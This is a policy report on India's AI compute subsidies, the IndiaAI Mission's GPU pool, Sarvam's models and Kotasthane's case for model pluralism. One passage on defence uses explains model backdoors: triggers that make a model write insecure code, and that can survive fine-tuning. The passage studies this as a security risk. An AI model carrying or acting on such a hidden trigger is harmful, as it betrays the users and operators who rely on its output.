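# Pranay Kotasthane on compute, GPUs and the IndiaAI Mission

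## Pranay Kotasthane and the design of the IndiaAI Mission

Pranay Kotasthane is an Indian policy analyst who writes on semiconductors, technology and geopolitics. He is deputy director of the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bengaluru, and chairs its High Tech Geopolitics Programme. He previously designed integrated circuits for mobile processors. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed him on the ChinaTalk podcast, says he did this at Texas Instruments and Qualcomm. According to his official biography, Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane*, he co-hosts *Puliyabaazi*, a Hindi-Urdu podcast on politics, policy and technology, and co-writes the public policy newsletter *Anticipating the Unintended* with an author who signs as RSJ. He has also co-written three books, including *When the Chips Are Down* (with Abhiram Manchi), on the geopolitics of semiconductors.

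The newsletter and podcast cover public policy in general, and the book is about chips, though Kotasthane returns to one of its arguments in his writing on AI: that keeping an adversary dependent on your products is an underrated strategy. His main text on AI strategy is *Should the US Sell Advanced GPUs to China?* (2026), which he wrote alone. In it he describes India as a "consumer-integrator" economy, one that builds services from chips and models made elsewhere, and recommends that the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, fund Indian-designed chips and software that runs on any maker's hardware. He also wrote the 2 May 2026 edition of Takshashila's newsletter Technopolitik, on governments' growing habit of treating technology as a security matter. Other Takshashila analysts, including Bharath Reddy, Sridhar Krishna and Satya Sahu, wrote the newsletter's pieces on AI budgets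 and American export rules, and their opinions should not be attributed to him.

### What GPUs do, and why governments took an interest

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that engineers first developed to draw images, which requires calculating the colours of many pixels at once. AI models require the same kind of processing. A model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying and adding those numbers repeatedly. Few of the multiplications depend on one another's results, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes long before a general-purpose processor (CPU). Training, in which developers adjust the parameters using huge quantities of data, requires the most intense bursts of computation. Inference, which means running a finished model, requires far less per query but continues for as long as people use the model. "Compute"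 is the usual word for the processing power that both use.

*Compute for India* (Mohanty, 2024) illustrates how much compute AI training requires. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about ten years on a machine performing a million billion operations a second. India's National Supercomputing Mission, the government's network of research machines, then had a total of 24.83 petaflops. Training GPT-3 would have occupied the whole network for about 147 days. The comparison is crude because operators rate supercomputers at a higher numerical precision than AI training requires, but leading models now take many times the compute of GPT-3.

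This became a matter for governments because the chips are expensive and, as Business Standard notes, a handful of global technology companies hold most of them. From October 2022 the United States also restricted China's access to advanced chips, which showed other importers that a foreign government could cut off their supply. Price was another problem for Indian buyers. In August 2024 Business Standard reported an estimate that renting GPUs through the cloud cost twice as much in India as in countries with large stocks of them.

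### The Mission as the cabinet approved it

Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced an AI mission at a summit in New Delhi in 2023, and an expert group convened by the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) reported that October. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March 2024 with ₹10,371.92 crore (₹103.7 billion, or about $1.3 billion) over five years. It relied on many of the group's recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The group had set its computing target in petaflops, but the cabinet called for 10,000 or more GPUs, "built through public-private partnership", according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*.

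Accounts of the Mission differ slightly on how much of the money is for compute. Mohanty, writing two months after the approval, puts it at about ₹4,568 crore. The official figure is ₹4,563.36 crore, which the government gave to the upper house of Parliament in MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024) and repeated in a Hindi answer to the lower house. The money is divided between the seven pillars as follows.

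| Pillar | ₹ crore | Share | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% | GPUs for start-ups, researchers and public bodies |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% | Indian foundation models |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% | Capital for AI start-ups |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% | University courses, fellowships, data labs in smaller cities |
| Application Development | 689.05 | 6.6% | AI tools for problems set by ministries and states |
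| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% | Access to non-personal data |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% | Tools and guidelines for responsible use |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% | Administration |

The second pillar covers foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Training one mostly means buying compute, so the first two pillars depend on each other. Together they account for 63% of the outlay.

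These are ceilings, and actual spending has been well below them. The Mission spent ₹19 crore in 2024–25, according to PRS, a research organisation that tracks Parliament. For 2025–26, the government first budgeted ₹2,000 crore and then cut the estimate to ₹800 crore, according to Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026). It has set aside ₹1,000 crore for 2026–27. The three years' amounts total about ₹1,819 crore, less than a fifth of the headline sum.

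### From tender to GPU-hour

In May 2024 the government had still not settled how it would supply the compute. The method became clear on 16 August, when IndiaAI, the unit under MeitY that runs the Mission, invited private firms to apply for "empanelment". Empanelment makes a firm an approved supplier at a set price but does not give it an order. Inc42 reported that the tender document said the invitation was not a procurement agreement.

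Nineteen firms bid. According to MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025), thirteen passed the first scrutiny and made presentations to a technical committee, which found ten eligible, among them Jio Platforms, Tata Communications, Yotta and E2E Networks. Officials opened the ten price bids on 22 January 2025. Each firm had quoted an hourly rate for every type of chip it offered, with separate rates for use on demand and for bookings of one, six and twelve months. The lowest bidder for a chip type (officials call it "L1") joined the panel first. Any other firm offering that chip could join if it matched the L1 price.

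E2E Networks, the lowest bidder, set the hourly price for one Nvidia H100 SXM, the faster version of a standard training chip, at ₹170 on demand and ₹130 on a twelve-month booking. The lowest bidder's machines are also rented first. According to CIO Insider, E2E had committed 700 H100s, and Yotta could offer its 8,192 only after users had taken all of E2E's.

The ministry advertised some large discounts from the market price, and a few deserve suspicion. E2E offered a module of eight H100s at ₹1,360 an hour, exactly eight times its price for one. Yet MeitY's table shows a 65% discount on the single chip and an 88% discount on the module, because the "market price" for the module is nearly three times that of eight separate chips. The auction also didn't produce low prices in every category. Eight H100s in the slower PCIe version cost ₹9,966 an hour, about seven times the rate for the faster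 module, presumably because few others bid in that category. The averages are a better guide. MeitY's *Current Status of AI Hardware Infrastructure* (2025), the minister's reply to Parliament that February, puts the average rate at ₹115.85 per GPU-hour (one GPU for one hour), 42% below market.

Firms received letters of intent on 7 February 2025 and had six months to install whatever was not yet running. Their empanelment lasts 36 months and may be extended by twelve. IndiaAI has since held further rounds so that suppliers can add newer chips and revise their rates. The pool had passed 38,000 GPUs by October 2026.

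Start-ups, small firms, academics, researchers and public bodies may apply for compute through an online portal, and IndiaAI decides which applicants to approve. An approved user picks a service from the panel and pays the set rate less a subsidy of up to 40%. Ministers often quote a figure of about ₹65 an hour, which reflects this subsidy. A 40% discount reduces the average rate of ₹115.85 to ₹69.51. The ₹65 is therefore roughly what a user pays for an average chip, not the full cost of the compute. An H100 on demand would still come to ₹102.

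Builders of foundation models get better terms. The state pays 100% of their training costs and 40% for inference, according to the Nagaland Post. There is some doubt about how this works in practice. A columnist in Rising Kashmir repeats the 100% figure but puts the subsidy for Sarvam AI, the largest recipient, at ₹98.68 crore on a project of ₹246.71 crore, which is 40% to the decimal point. The ministry's call for proposals allowed for equity stakes as well as grants, so the rest may have come by another route. The point is not a small one, because model builders are where the money goes. Over 85% of a compute subsidy of more than ₹1,100 crore went to home-grown models, by the Takshashila budget note's count. (The note describes the sum as disbursed, which is hard to square with total Mission spending of some ₹819 crore in the first two years. It may include subsidies that IndiaAI had approved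 and not yet paid.)

### Who owns the chips, and who pays when they stand idle

Cloud firms own the GPUs in the IndiaAI Mission's pool. In the Press Information Bureau's *India's AI Revolution* (2025), the government wrote of a "common computing facility" with 18,693 GPUs, which can suggest a single state-owned site. That figure was the number ten companies had offered between them, and 14,461 of those GPUs were already in the companies' own data centres. The state does own AI machines outside the pool, but far fewer. Its AIRAWAT and PARAM Siddhi-AI systems have 656 Nvidia A100s between them, and the National Supercomputing Mission was commissioning another 1,132 GPUs in early 2025.

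The company that owns the chips bears the loss when no one rents them. If a start-up books 64 H100s for a 30-day month at E2E's one-month rate of ₹149 per GPU-hour, the bill for 46,080 GPU-hours is about ₹6.87 million. The state pays up to ₹2.75 million of that, and the start-up pays the rest. If no one books those chips, the state pays nothing, but E2E still has to cover their purchase price, upkeep and depreciation unless it can rent them to someone outside the scheme. The terms MeitY announced in January 2025 include no promise to buy a minimum number of hours.

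Cloud firms normally bill a reservation for its whole term, so the user and the state would split the cost of any reserved hours the user wastes. Where the state covers 100% of the bill, it would bear all of that cost.

The suppliers' complaints fit this reading. Bidders in the fourth round warned that rising costs and short contracts made large investments hard to sustain, according to *Nine firms clear technical stage in IndiaAI GPU tender*. A firm with guaranteed revenue would have less reason to worry about the length of its contract. In March 2026, Telecomlive's *Underused GPUs raise questions about IndiaAI capacity build-out* reported that only a fifth of the portal's GPUs were in use, so the risk to suppliers is real.

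### Why the government subsidised use

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at MeitY, gave the official reasoning at the AI Impact Summit. Outlook Business' *India to Drive Private Investment in AI Infra by Subsidising Compute* reports him saying that the government wants private companies to invest in data centres, and that it chose to subsidise access to computing instead of the data centres themselves. "In effect, we have underwritten the market," he added, so that researchers, start-ups, small firms and students could afford it. "Underwritten" overstates the government's role, because an underwriter takes the loss when buyers fail to appear, and here the cloud firms take it. The subsidy makes customers more likely by cutting the price they pay.

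Krishnan also claimed that Indian users pay about $0.65 an hour, against $2.50 to $3 abroad. He may have been thinking of the ₹65 figure, which was worth slightly more. Either way, he was comparing a subsidised average across many kinds of chip, some of them weak, with an international rate that looks like the price of a good one. Compute under the Mission is cheaper than abroad, but probably not four times cheaper for a team that needs H100s.

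On another occasion Krishnan called the partnership with private providers "both innovative and frugal", as Indian Masterminds reported. The claim of frugality is easier to defend than the price comparison. When the Mission began, nobody knew how much compute Indians would use. Participants at the meetings Mohanty summarised in 2024 complained that there was no reliable data on use, and some suspected that the state's existing supercomputers were underused. Most start-ups seemed to be running models, not training them. Participants also worried that the best chips of the day would be obsolete within a few years. A government that buys 10,000 GPUs under those conditions is betting on both demand and technology, whereas paying by the hour ties its spending to use and leaves the ageing hardware with its owners. Renting also lets it start sooner, as a contributor to Business Standard argued in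 May 2024 when recommending a panel of Indian vendors.

The government also made a social argument. It said in March 2025 that large corporations control AI infrastructure in many countries, and that an open marketplace would give small players a chance to innovate. But IndiaAI has to decide which users deserve the subsidy, and it has to keep setting the panel's prices. Panicker and Reddy, two of Kotasthane's colleagues at Takshashila, objected to this in *India's AI compute conundrum* when the ministry opened the panel to continuous applications. They thought the process would get in the way of the market and create bureaucratic hurdles for both suppliers and users.

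## The subsidised GPU pool and whether the state should provide it

Kotasthane has published very little about the GPU pool itself. He has advised the IndiaAI Mission to fund Indian chip designs and hardware-neutral software, but that advice doesn't settle whether the state was right to subsidise GPU-hours. Subtext by Zerodha's interview *Pranay Kotasthane on navigating an uncertain world* similarly presents his idea of working on the software layer between models and chips as a third option for India, alongside home-grown language models and a local chip factory.

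The argument against state-backed compute comes from Kotasthane's colleagues, chiefly Bharath Reddy. *A Pathway to AI Governance* (2023), a Takshashila Institution paper that favours competitive markets for AI models and public support for open-source AI, acknowledges comments from Kotasthane and three others. That he commented on a draft is weak evidence that he shares the paper's views.

### The market-failure argument

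Reddy made the basic case for a rethink in a Moneycontrol column soon after the government announced a ₹10,000 crore plan for AI computing. He accepted that AI has great potential and many uses, but objected to the use of public funds, which he wanted the government to concentrate on "areas that are not typically addressed by the private sector".

Under a standard test in public finance, a government has a reason to pay for something when private firms would supply too little of it, usually because they can't charge everyone who benefits. Basic research is the textbook case. A GPU-hour is different because one customer uses it at a time and the owner can bill that customer. If Indian cloud firms install few GPUs, the most likely reason is that they expect few buyers, which is not in itself a market failure.

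Private investment has since grown, and Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?* (October 2026) counts more than $300 billion of commitments to Indian data centres in a year, over 500 times the Mission's whole compute budget. This gives Reddy's case only limited support, because Rhodium attributes the boom partly to a 20-year tax holiday and to state concessions on land, power and duties, so it isn't what an unaided market would have done. Rhodium also expects the data centres to serve mainly foreign customers, and a small Indian start-up gains little from GPUs that an American company has reserved.

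The better reply to Reddy is that some users can't afford compute at market prices. Kumar (2024), in *BharatCompute for AI ascendancy*, argued for public compute for those priced out of a market where a GPU-hour cost between $1 and $4. A start-up can't easily borrow against a model it has not trained, and a university lab may produce results that are useful to everyone but make no profit. These are sound reasons to subsidise small firms and researchers, but weaker reasons for the government to choose the suppliers and fix their prices.

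In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026), a physicist who writes a column on AI, puts the test more bluntly by asking whether something would happen anyway without public money. He answers that compute is getting cheaper whether or not India pays for it, while unrecorded Indian speech disappears with its speakers. He is probably too confident about prices. The cost of reaching a given level of AI ability keeps falling, but the rent on a particular chip can hold up for years. According to Rising Kashmir, CoreWeave, a large American GPU cloud, has re-leased returned Nvidia chips of the H100's generation at close to their original rates. Sahdev would in any case keep the compute subsidy and redirect only "the marginal rupee" towards recording small languages and scanning public archives. That proposal easily passes Reddy's test, since hardly anyone can make money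 from such recordings.

### The trouble with matching the lowest price

In April 2025 Panicker and Reddy examined how the Mission buys compute. They granted that the subsidy would stimulate demand in the near term and might help Indian cloud firms develop. They also thought continuous applications could let in new suppliers and make a cartel harder to sustain. But they doubted whether the rule that every supplier must match the lowest bid could last. Some vendors had bid as much as 89% below the market price, and one attributed this to "doing things that were never done before to reduce operational costs".

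The worry is reasonable. If one firm bids below what the others can afford, they have to stay out, accept losses or cut back on service, and none of them has much reason to buy the next generation of chips. But the 89% figure overstates the danger, because the largest discounts are measured against the ministry's inflated module prices. Even so, the bidders' complaints in the fourth round are what one would expect if Panicker and Reddy are right.

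### What the pool holds and what a large job costs

The pool grew quickly and then levelled off. The first round of bids, in January 2025, produced 18,693 GPUs. ORF Middle East gives roughly 34,000 for the Mission's launch in 2024, but that count must date from later, since the cabinet had asked for only 10,000 and even the first round produced far fewer. By 25 March 2026 the ministry reported more than 38,000 GPUs and 190 approved projects, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The figure was still "more than 38,000" in August and October.

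The ministry describes these GPUs as "onboarded", which is vaguer than "installed". More than a fifth of the first 18,693 were not yet in place when the government announced them. If part of the current total has also been promised but not installed, the pool is smaller than advertised and its working GPUs are busier than the usage figures suggest.

The advertised price of about ₹65 per GPU-hour also needs careful interpretation. A 30-day training job on 4,096 H100s, the number that Rising Kashmir reports for Sarvam AI, takes 4,096 × 24 × 30 = 2,949,120 GPU-hours. The table gives several prices for that job. The foreign rates are the $2.50 to $3 that Krishnan quoted in Outlook Business, converted at ₹90 to the dollar.

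| Basis | ₹ per GPU-hour | Cost of the job, ₹ crore |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised subsidised rate | 65 | 19.2 |
| One-month H100 rate, less 40% | 89.40 | 26.4 |
| One-month H100 rate, no subsidy | 149 | 43.9 |
| Krishnan's foreign rate, low end | 225 | 66.4 |
| Krishnan's foreign rate, high end | 270 | 79.6 |

At the advertised rate, the job costs less than a third of the foreign price. At the panel's actual H100 rate, a user with the ordinary subsidy would pay about 40% of the low foreign price. Most of the saving comes from the auction, which lowers the price by ₹76 an hour before any subsidy. The subsidy takes off another ₹60. For a foundation-model builder with a full subsidy, the state would pay the whole ₹43.9 crore.

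### Why most of the GPUs stood idle

Takshashila Institution's *Democratising Compute in India*, from February 2026, reports 15,114 GPUs in use out of about 40,000, or 38%, and just over 300 users. A month later, Telecomlive put the share in use at a fifth. Most of the pool was idle by either figure, and the two may differ because they count different things, such as GPUs allotted to users and GPUs actually running. The often-repeated claim that over three-quarters of the pool sat unused comes from an Economic Times report with the same headline as Telecomlive's, so those two reports are probably one piece of evidence.

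The Takshashila article suggests that bureaucracy may be to blame. Start-ups need official recognition and a record of AI work, while researchers need an h-index of at least 5 (five papers with five or more citations each) or an equivalent record. Few new doctoral students would qualify on their own. Applicants must also submit a detailed proposal and wait for approval. Requests below 5,000 GPU-hours get automatic approval once a month, and a committee reviews larger ones.

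These rules can't explain most of the idle capacity, though they are surely a nuisance. Five thousand GPU-hours, the most that automatic approval allows, is enough to run an eight-GPU server for 26 days, so a small team can do substantial work without going to the committee. But small teams could not fill the pool. The roughly 25,000 idle GPUs could supply about 18 million GPU-hours a month, and using them all would take some 3,600 more users at that limit, twelve times as many as the portal had.

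Large users matter far more. Sarvam alone accounted for 27% of the pool's use that February if all 4,096 of its GPUs were running. Large training jobs also need chips housed together on one fast network, because the chips constantly exchange results. Idle GPUs scattered among several suppliers can't meet that need, and older types may be too slow. The ministry planned to add 25,000 GPUs, mostly Nvidia's newer B200s, while a similar number stood idle. That plan makes more sense if the idle GPUs were the wrong kind, but this is only a plausible guess without a breakdown of use by chip type.

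Rhodium blames weak domestic demand. This fits what was known in 2024, when most Indian start-ups seemed to be running models rather than training them. A firm that wants to add AI to its product can pay a model company for each query and never rent a GPU, so demand for AI can be strong while demand for the pool is weak. But the Government of India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* describes "a corresponding increase in demand" for GPUs as data centres and cloud services grow. That may be true of the country as a whole, but the portal's figures don't show it. Rising Kashmir points out that the subsidy also makes demand harder to judge, because nobody knows how many of the present users would pay full price.

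The debate has also mostly missed a budget problem. If all 38,000 GPUs ran for a year at the first round's average rate of ₹115.85, a 40% subsidy would cost the state about ₹1,543 crore, and a full subsidy about ₹3,856 crore. The Mission has ₹1,000 crore for all seven of its pillars in 2026–27, so it could not afford either. Money wasn't the constraint in 2025–26, when the Mission used well under half of its original budget, but it would quickly become one if demand rose. The Takshashila article reports that most of the subsidised compute is idle, then says officials must limit access because it is scarce. The limited money for subsidies explains this apparent contradiction.

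Weak demand for training is therefore probably the main cause, followed by the mix of chips, and the access rules mostly harm small users.

### Would vouchers work better?

The Takshashila article proposes giving users vouchers to spend with any cloud provider that meets common technical standards, including Amazon, Microsoft and Indian companies. Users would get machines immediately through an ordinary cloud dashboard. In return, they would have to release the models and datasets they produced, so that the subsidy would increase what is publicly available.

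The argument about who can pay supports vouchers more than it supports the present pool, because vouchers help users and let them choose the supplier and chip. Officials would also see which chips people want, but they would still have to decide who deserves a voucher and check that nobody resold it. The release rule could put off the start-ups the Mission most wants to attract, since for many of them the trained model is the product.

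The larger difficulty is cost. The panel's average rate of ₹115.85 an hour is 42% below market, which implies a market price near ₹200. The state now pays about ₹46 an hour to bring the user's price down to ₹69.51. If users spent vouchers at market prices, the state would have to pay about ₹130, or 2.8 times as much, for the same result. The ministry's estimate of the market price may be too high, and competition for voucher-holders might lower prices, but the auction's discount is a real benefit that the proposal would give up. Panicker and Reddy could answer that the discount isn't worth much if suppliers can't sustain it.

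*The Case for Open Compute Architecture* (2026), a later paper also from the Takshashila Institution, calls for public money to build infrastructure that India can "own and modify, rather than just access and rent". It recommends open tools and blueprints for chip design, and public clusters that don't tie users to one maker's hardware. Vouchers for Amazon's cloud, by contrast, would pay only for rented access. The two proposals can coexist if vouchers serve today's users and the open designs are a long-term investment, but they would compete for the same small budget. Kotasthane's advice to the Mission is much closer to the open-architecture proposal.

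### Is the pool too small?

Defenders of the Mission can argue that cheap access removes a real barrier. The start-up executives, researchers and cloud specialists Business Standard interviewed in 2026 broadly agreed, calling subsidised compute an important step, though one unlikely to close India's gap in AI capability on its own. Low average use doesn't refute them, because a laboratory that could not otherwise have trained its model benefits even if other GPUs are idle.

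The Mission's chief executive expects India to need over 100,000 GPUs for the next phase of research, according to *India AI Mission CEO highlights plans to scale GPU capacity beyond 100000*. In May 2024 the Carnegie Endowment had already recorded the view that the target of 10,000 GPUs was conservative, along with a concern that the Mission was biased towards hardware. Running 100,000 GPUs all year would cost about ₹4,059 crore in subsidy at the 40% rate, four times the Mission's current annual budget. That is hard to justify before the existing GPUs find users, although a mostly idle pool can still be too small for a few very large training jobs.

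Kailash Nadh, a technologist whom the 2023 Takshashila paper thanked alongside Kotasthane, questioned the target itself. Nadh (2025) wrote just after the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model for about $5 million. He called GPUs "a means to an end" and asked whether India should base its idea of AI sovereignty on them when AI's hardware needs could change so fast. Cheaper training could also raise demand for the pool by leading more Indian teams to attempt it.

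### Diffusion instead of chip counts

If the main shortage is of users, the obvious alternative is to promote AI diffusion, the spread of AI through firms and public services. Kotasthane's colleagues wrote about this in the autumn of 2026. Takshashila Institution's *Artificial Intelligence* page lists a paper by Reddy and Panicker of 30 September, "Why and How India Should Accelerate AI Diffusion". In an Indian Express article on 15 October, Arindam Goswami urged India to stop counting its AI chips and ask for results, and in a blog post on 27 October he distinguished AI infrastructure from AI diffusion.

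Outside Takshashila, Tyagi (2026) argues similarly in *What the Union Budget 2026 Can—and Should Not—Do for AI* that India can't outspend the largest technology companies on compute, but can shape demand and make adoption easier. In *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan would judge the country's progress by the depth of its AI industry rather than the compute the government has allocated.

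Diffusion is attractive because a hospital or a small manufacturer gains from AI only by using it, no matter who trained the model or where the chips are. The state can also use AI itself. Bhashini, the government's language platform, covers 22 languages and, by Sahdev's account, handled around 2.5 billion requests in 2026. The 300 portal users are unlikely to create as much demand for AI.

Yet Reddy's original test applies here too. If AI saves a company money, the company has reason to adopt it without help, so a general adoption subsidy would be as open to objection as a GPU subsidy. The case for state support is strongest for public services, shared datasets and training, where private firms can't collect all the benefits. Diffusion also wouldn't secure India's access to the foreign models and chips that most users would rely on.

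Kotasthane's position on the subsidised GPU pool has to be inferred. He chairs the programme in which Reddy, Panicker and Goswami work, but he is not an author of the diffusion paper. Between August and October 2026 he co-wrote three pieces with Reddy, two on China's open models and one on narratives and chokepoints in AI geopolitics. His description of India as a "consumer-integrator" is consistent with his colleagues' emphasis on use. However, he recommends that the Mission spend on chip design and software, which would widen India's choice of suppliers without directly bringing the pool more users.

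## Home-grown AI models and how much sovereignty India needs

In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up and the largest recipient of the IndiaAI Mission's compute subsidy, to build an Indian foundation model. On 6 March 2026 Sarvam released two open-weight models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, which anyone can download, run and modify.

### What the model funding produced

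According to Kotasthane, the larger model is the first of its size that an Indian company has trained from scratch instead of adapting a foreign one. Sarvam concentrated on text in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages. The model has a "mixture-of-experts" design, so it uses only some of its parameters for any given query and costs less to run. The operator still has to hold all 105 billion parameters in memory. At two bytes each, they take up 210 gigabytes, which is too much for two 80-gigabyte H100s but fits easily on a standard server with eight. A ministry could therefore run its own copy on a single server that nobody abroad could switch off.

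BharatGen, a consortium of universities led by IIT Bombay, has received more public money than Sarvam but has shown a smaller model, with 17 billion parameters. The government awarded it ₹989 crore, about ten times the subsidy reported for Sarvam, though the award presumably pays for more than one model. The government has selected twelve companies to build foundation models, according to Outlook Business, which also relays a report that the IT firm HCLTech may lead a $300 million investment in Sarvam. That investment, about ₹2,850 crore, would exceed the Mission's five-year budget for Indian models and make Sarvam much less dependent on the state.

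Kotasthane accepts that Sarvam's model does not match the most capable models in scale, but he thinks it shows that India can build its own models for multilingual services, government and defence. He gives no test results for those uses, and general benchmarks would not show how well the model performs in them. A state government, for example, needs to know whether Sarvam's model answers a farmer's question in Telugu better than a free Chinese model or a paid American one.

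### Sovereignty for a few uses, pluralism for the rest

Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build or run without a foreign firm's or government's permission. Kotasthane thinks full sovereignty, from energy and chips up to applications, is "neither achievable nor desirable" for India. He would reserve it for military AI, intelligence analysis and the protection of critical infrastructure.

Training costs support his first point. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) estimates that training a frontier open-weight model costs around $200 million. That is about ₹1,900 crore at the exchange rate in the HCLTech report, or nearly all of the Mission's five-year budget for Indian models. A model trained with that money would probably fall behind within a year.

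Kotasthane's argument about whether home-grown models are desirable follows from India's position as a consumer-integrator. An IT services firm wants the best model for each job and gains little from using an Indian one. He therefore recommends model pluralism for most purposes, which means deliberately using American, Chinese and Indian models side by side. The table lists what he would use each for and what India would lose if a supplier cut off access.

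| Models | Kotasthane's use for them | Who could cut India off | What India would keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| American proprietary | Wherever they perform best | The company or the US government | Nothing, because the company runs the model |
| Chinese open-weight | Commercial and enterprise work | Beijing, by stopping new releases | The copies it had downloaded |
| Indian, such as Sarvam's | Defence, intelligence, critical infrastructure | No foreign government, though the chips are imported | The model and the people who made it |

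Kotasthane prefers to think of AI as a general-purpose technology, whose benefits come from wide use. South Asia Scan (2026), a series from the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, by contrast describes large language models as strategic assets that affect state capacity and geopolitical leverage. On that view, a country loses something by buying them even when the supply is reliable.

His "narrow set of applications" may also be broad. India's official list of critical sectors includes banking, power, telecoms, transport and government. If every bank's fraud-detection system needs a sovereign model, the exception covers a good part of the economy. He doesn't say whether he means only the tools that defend such systems against attack, which would be a much smaller category.

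### Is fine-tuning enough for defence?

Kotasthane does not think these sensitive uses require India to train frontier models from scratch. India can take reliable open models, fine-tune them at home (train them further for a particular use) and run them on machines it controls. He cites Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter model as proof that this is workable, but the example doesn't fit, because three pages earlier he praises Sarvam for not making that model by fine-tuning a foreign one.

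The main doubt about fine-tuning a foreign model is whether the result is safe enough for an army. Sarvam's model has no foreign base, so it provides no evidence on that question. A team that can train a large model from scratch can also fine-tune one, which takes far less compute and data, but few people doubted that Indian engineers could do this.

His own discussion of backdoors suggests that it often isn't. A backdoor is a hidden response trained into a model. The model behaves normally until its input contains a particular phrase or pattern, which triggers a different behaviour, such as writing code with a security hole in it. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it on new examples. If none of those examples contains the trigger, fine-tuning is unlikely to remove the response, and the new owner can't easily test for a trigger they don't know about.

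Kotasthane cites research in which some backdoors survived fine-tuning. He adds that nobody can audit the original training data afterwards. He calls the remaining doubt "an instant disqualifier" where an adversary may have had access to the training.

For defence, this rules out Chinese base models, which he and his co-authors rate above American open-weight models in coding and agentic work. That leaves American, European and Indian models. India does not regard the United States as an adversary, but it can't audit an American company's training data either. A cautious defence ministry that accepted Kotasthane's reasoning would want an Indian-trained base model. The ministry would then not have to trust a foreign developer, but some risk would remain because much training text comes from the web, where anyone can plant material.

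The backdoor problem is a better reason for India to fund Sarvam than the one Kotasthane offers, and it weakens his claim that fine-tuning is enough. The expense need not be prohibitive. If the ₹246.71 crore reported for Sarvam's project is the full cost, India got its own mid-sized base model for about an eighth of the price of a frontier one.

A point Kotasthane made about chips also supports training models from scratch. In *China Touts AI Clout, But Its Openness Won’t Last*, Kotasthane (2026) wrote that process knowledge "ultimately lives in people", and that this makes the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC irreplaceable. The knowledge needed to train large models probably lives in people too. A country that only fine-tunes will have few people who know how to train a base model when a supplier fails it. Yet in their August paper, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy recommend that India build capacity in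 applications, data, fine-tuning and the design of chips for running models on local devices, and leave base models off the list. In April, writing alone, he had wanted India to build "sovereign models like Sarvam". The difference may come from his co-authors, or he may regard Sarvam as an exception.

### How long Chinese models will stay free

Pluralism works only while somebody keeps publishing good models, and at present mostly Chinese companies do. Kotasthane and colleagues cite a study by OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, which found that Chinese open models' share of use rose from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% a year later. They also cite a July 2026 Nikkei Asia report that Indian companies were switching to Chinese models to save money. One investor in that report said start-ups were cutting costs by "an order of magnitude".

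Kotasthane and his co-authors think Chinese companies give away expensive models for several reasons. Training costs Chinese labs less than American ones, partly because they build on one another's releases and partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Free models bring China prestige and make it harder for American companies to charge high prices. Cheap capital from state-controlled banks helps firms bear the losses. Alibaba's large cloud business also earns money when customers rent its machines to run its free models.

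The paper gives $294,000 as the cost of training DeepSeek's R1, but that figure covers only the last stage and leaves out the roughly $5 million spent on the base model. The evidence for cheap training is therefore weaker than the paper's figure suggests, though even the larger sum is low by American standards.

The cloud explanation is persuasive for Alibaba but does little to explain Moonshot AI, a start-up that publishes the Kimi models. The paper quotes its founder, Yang Zhilin, who said in 2024, before Moonshot opened its models, that a company with a leading model would very likely be irrational to give it away, though a laggard might. If Yang was right, Chinese labs will have less reason to publish their best work as they catch up with the Americans, which is when India would most want it.

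Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, see Beijing's support for openness as a way to offset its shortage of compute. Kotasthane and his colleagues reject a version of this theory, in which Chinese labs publish models because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. They point out that Alibaba has more GPUs than any other Chinese firm and also releases the most models. The objection is fair, but Alibaba profits from its cloud business, so it is weak evidence about the motives of firms that don't have one. The dispute matters to India because, if a chip shortage explains the openness, better Chinese chips could end that openness.

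Kotasthane has made two conflicting forecasts of when China will restrict its AI models. On 23 July 2026, in his own name, he predicted export controls on frontier open-weight models before 1 January 2028, possibly through licences, delayed releases, size limits or restrictions on use. Two weeks later he and his co-authors wrote that gradual restrictions of much the same kinds would most likely begin in late 2028, about a year after his earlier deadline. They reasoned that Beijing would first wait until hundreds of labs had shrunk to a handful it could coordinate, foreign developers had become dependent on Chinese cloud services, and labs elsewhere were publishing enough good models to keep American prices down without China's help.

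Events so far support the earlier date. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. The draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), but it exempts technology already released as open source and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

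If the final rules require a lab to obtain a licence before it publishes a new frontier model, the forecast Kotasthane made on his own will have come true, though only technically if the licence is a formality. There is some reason to expect lenient rules. Webster (2026) noted in August that people had been predicting a clampdown since January 2025 "yet the open releases have kept coming", and that Xi Jinping had just endorsed open source. Takshashila Institution's AI page lists articles on the draft rules by Reddy and Goswami, but none by Kotasthane.

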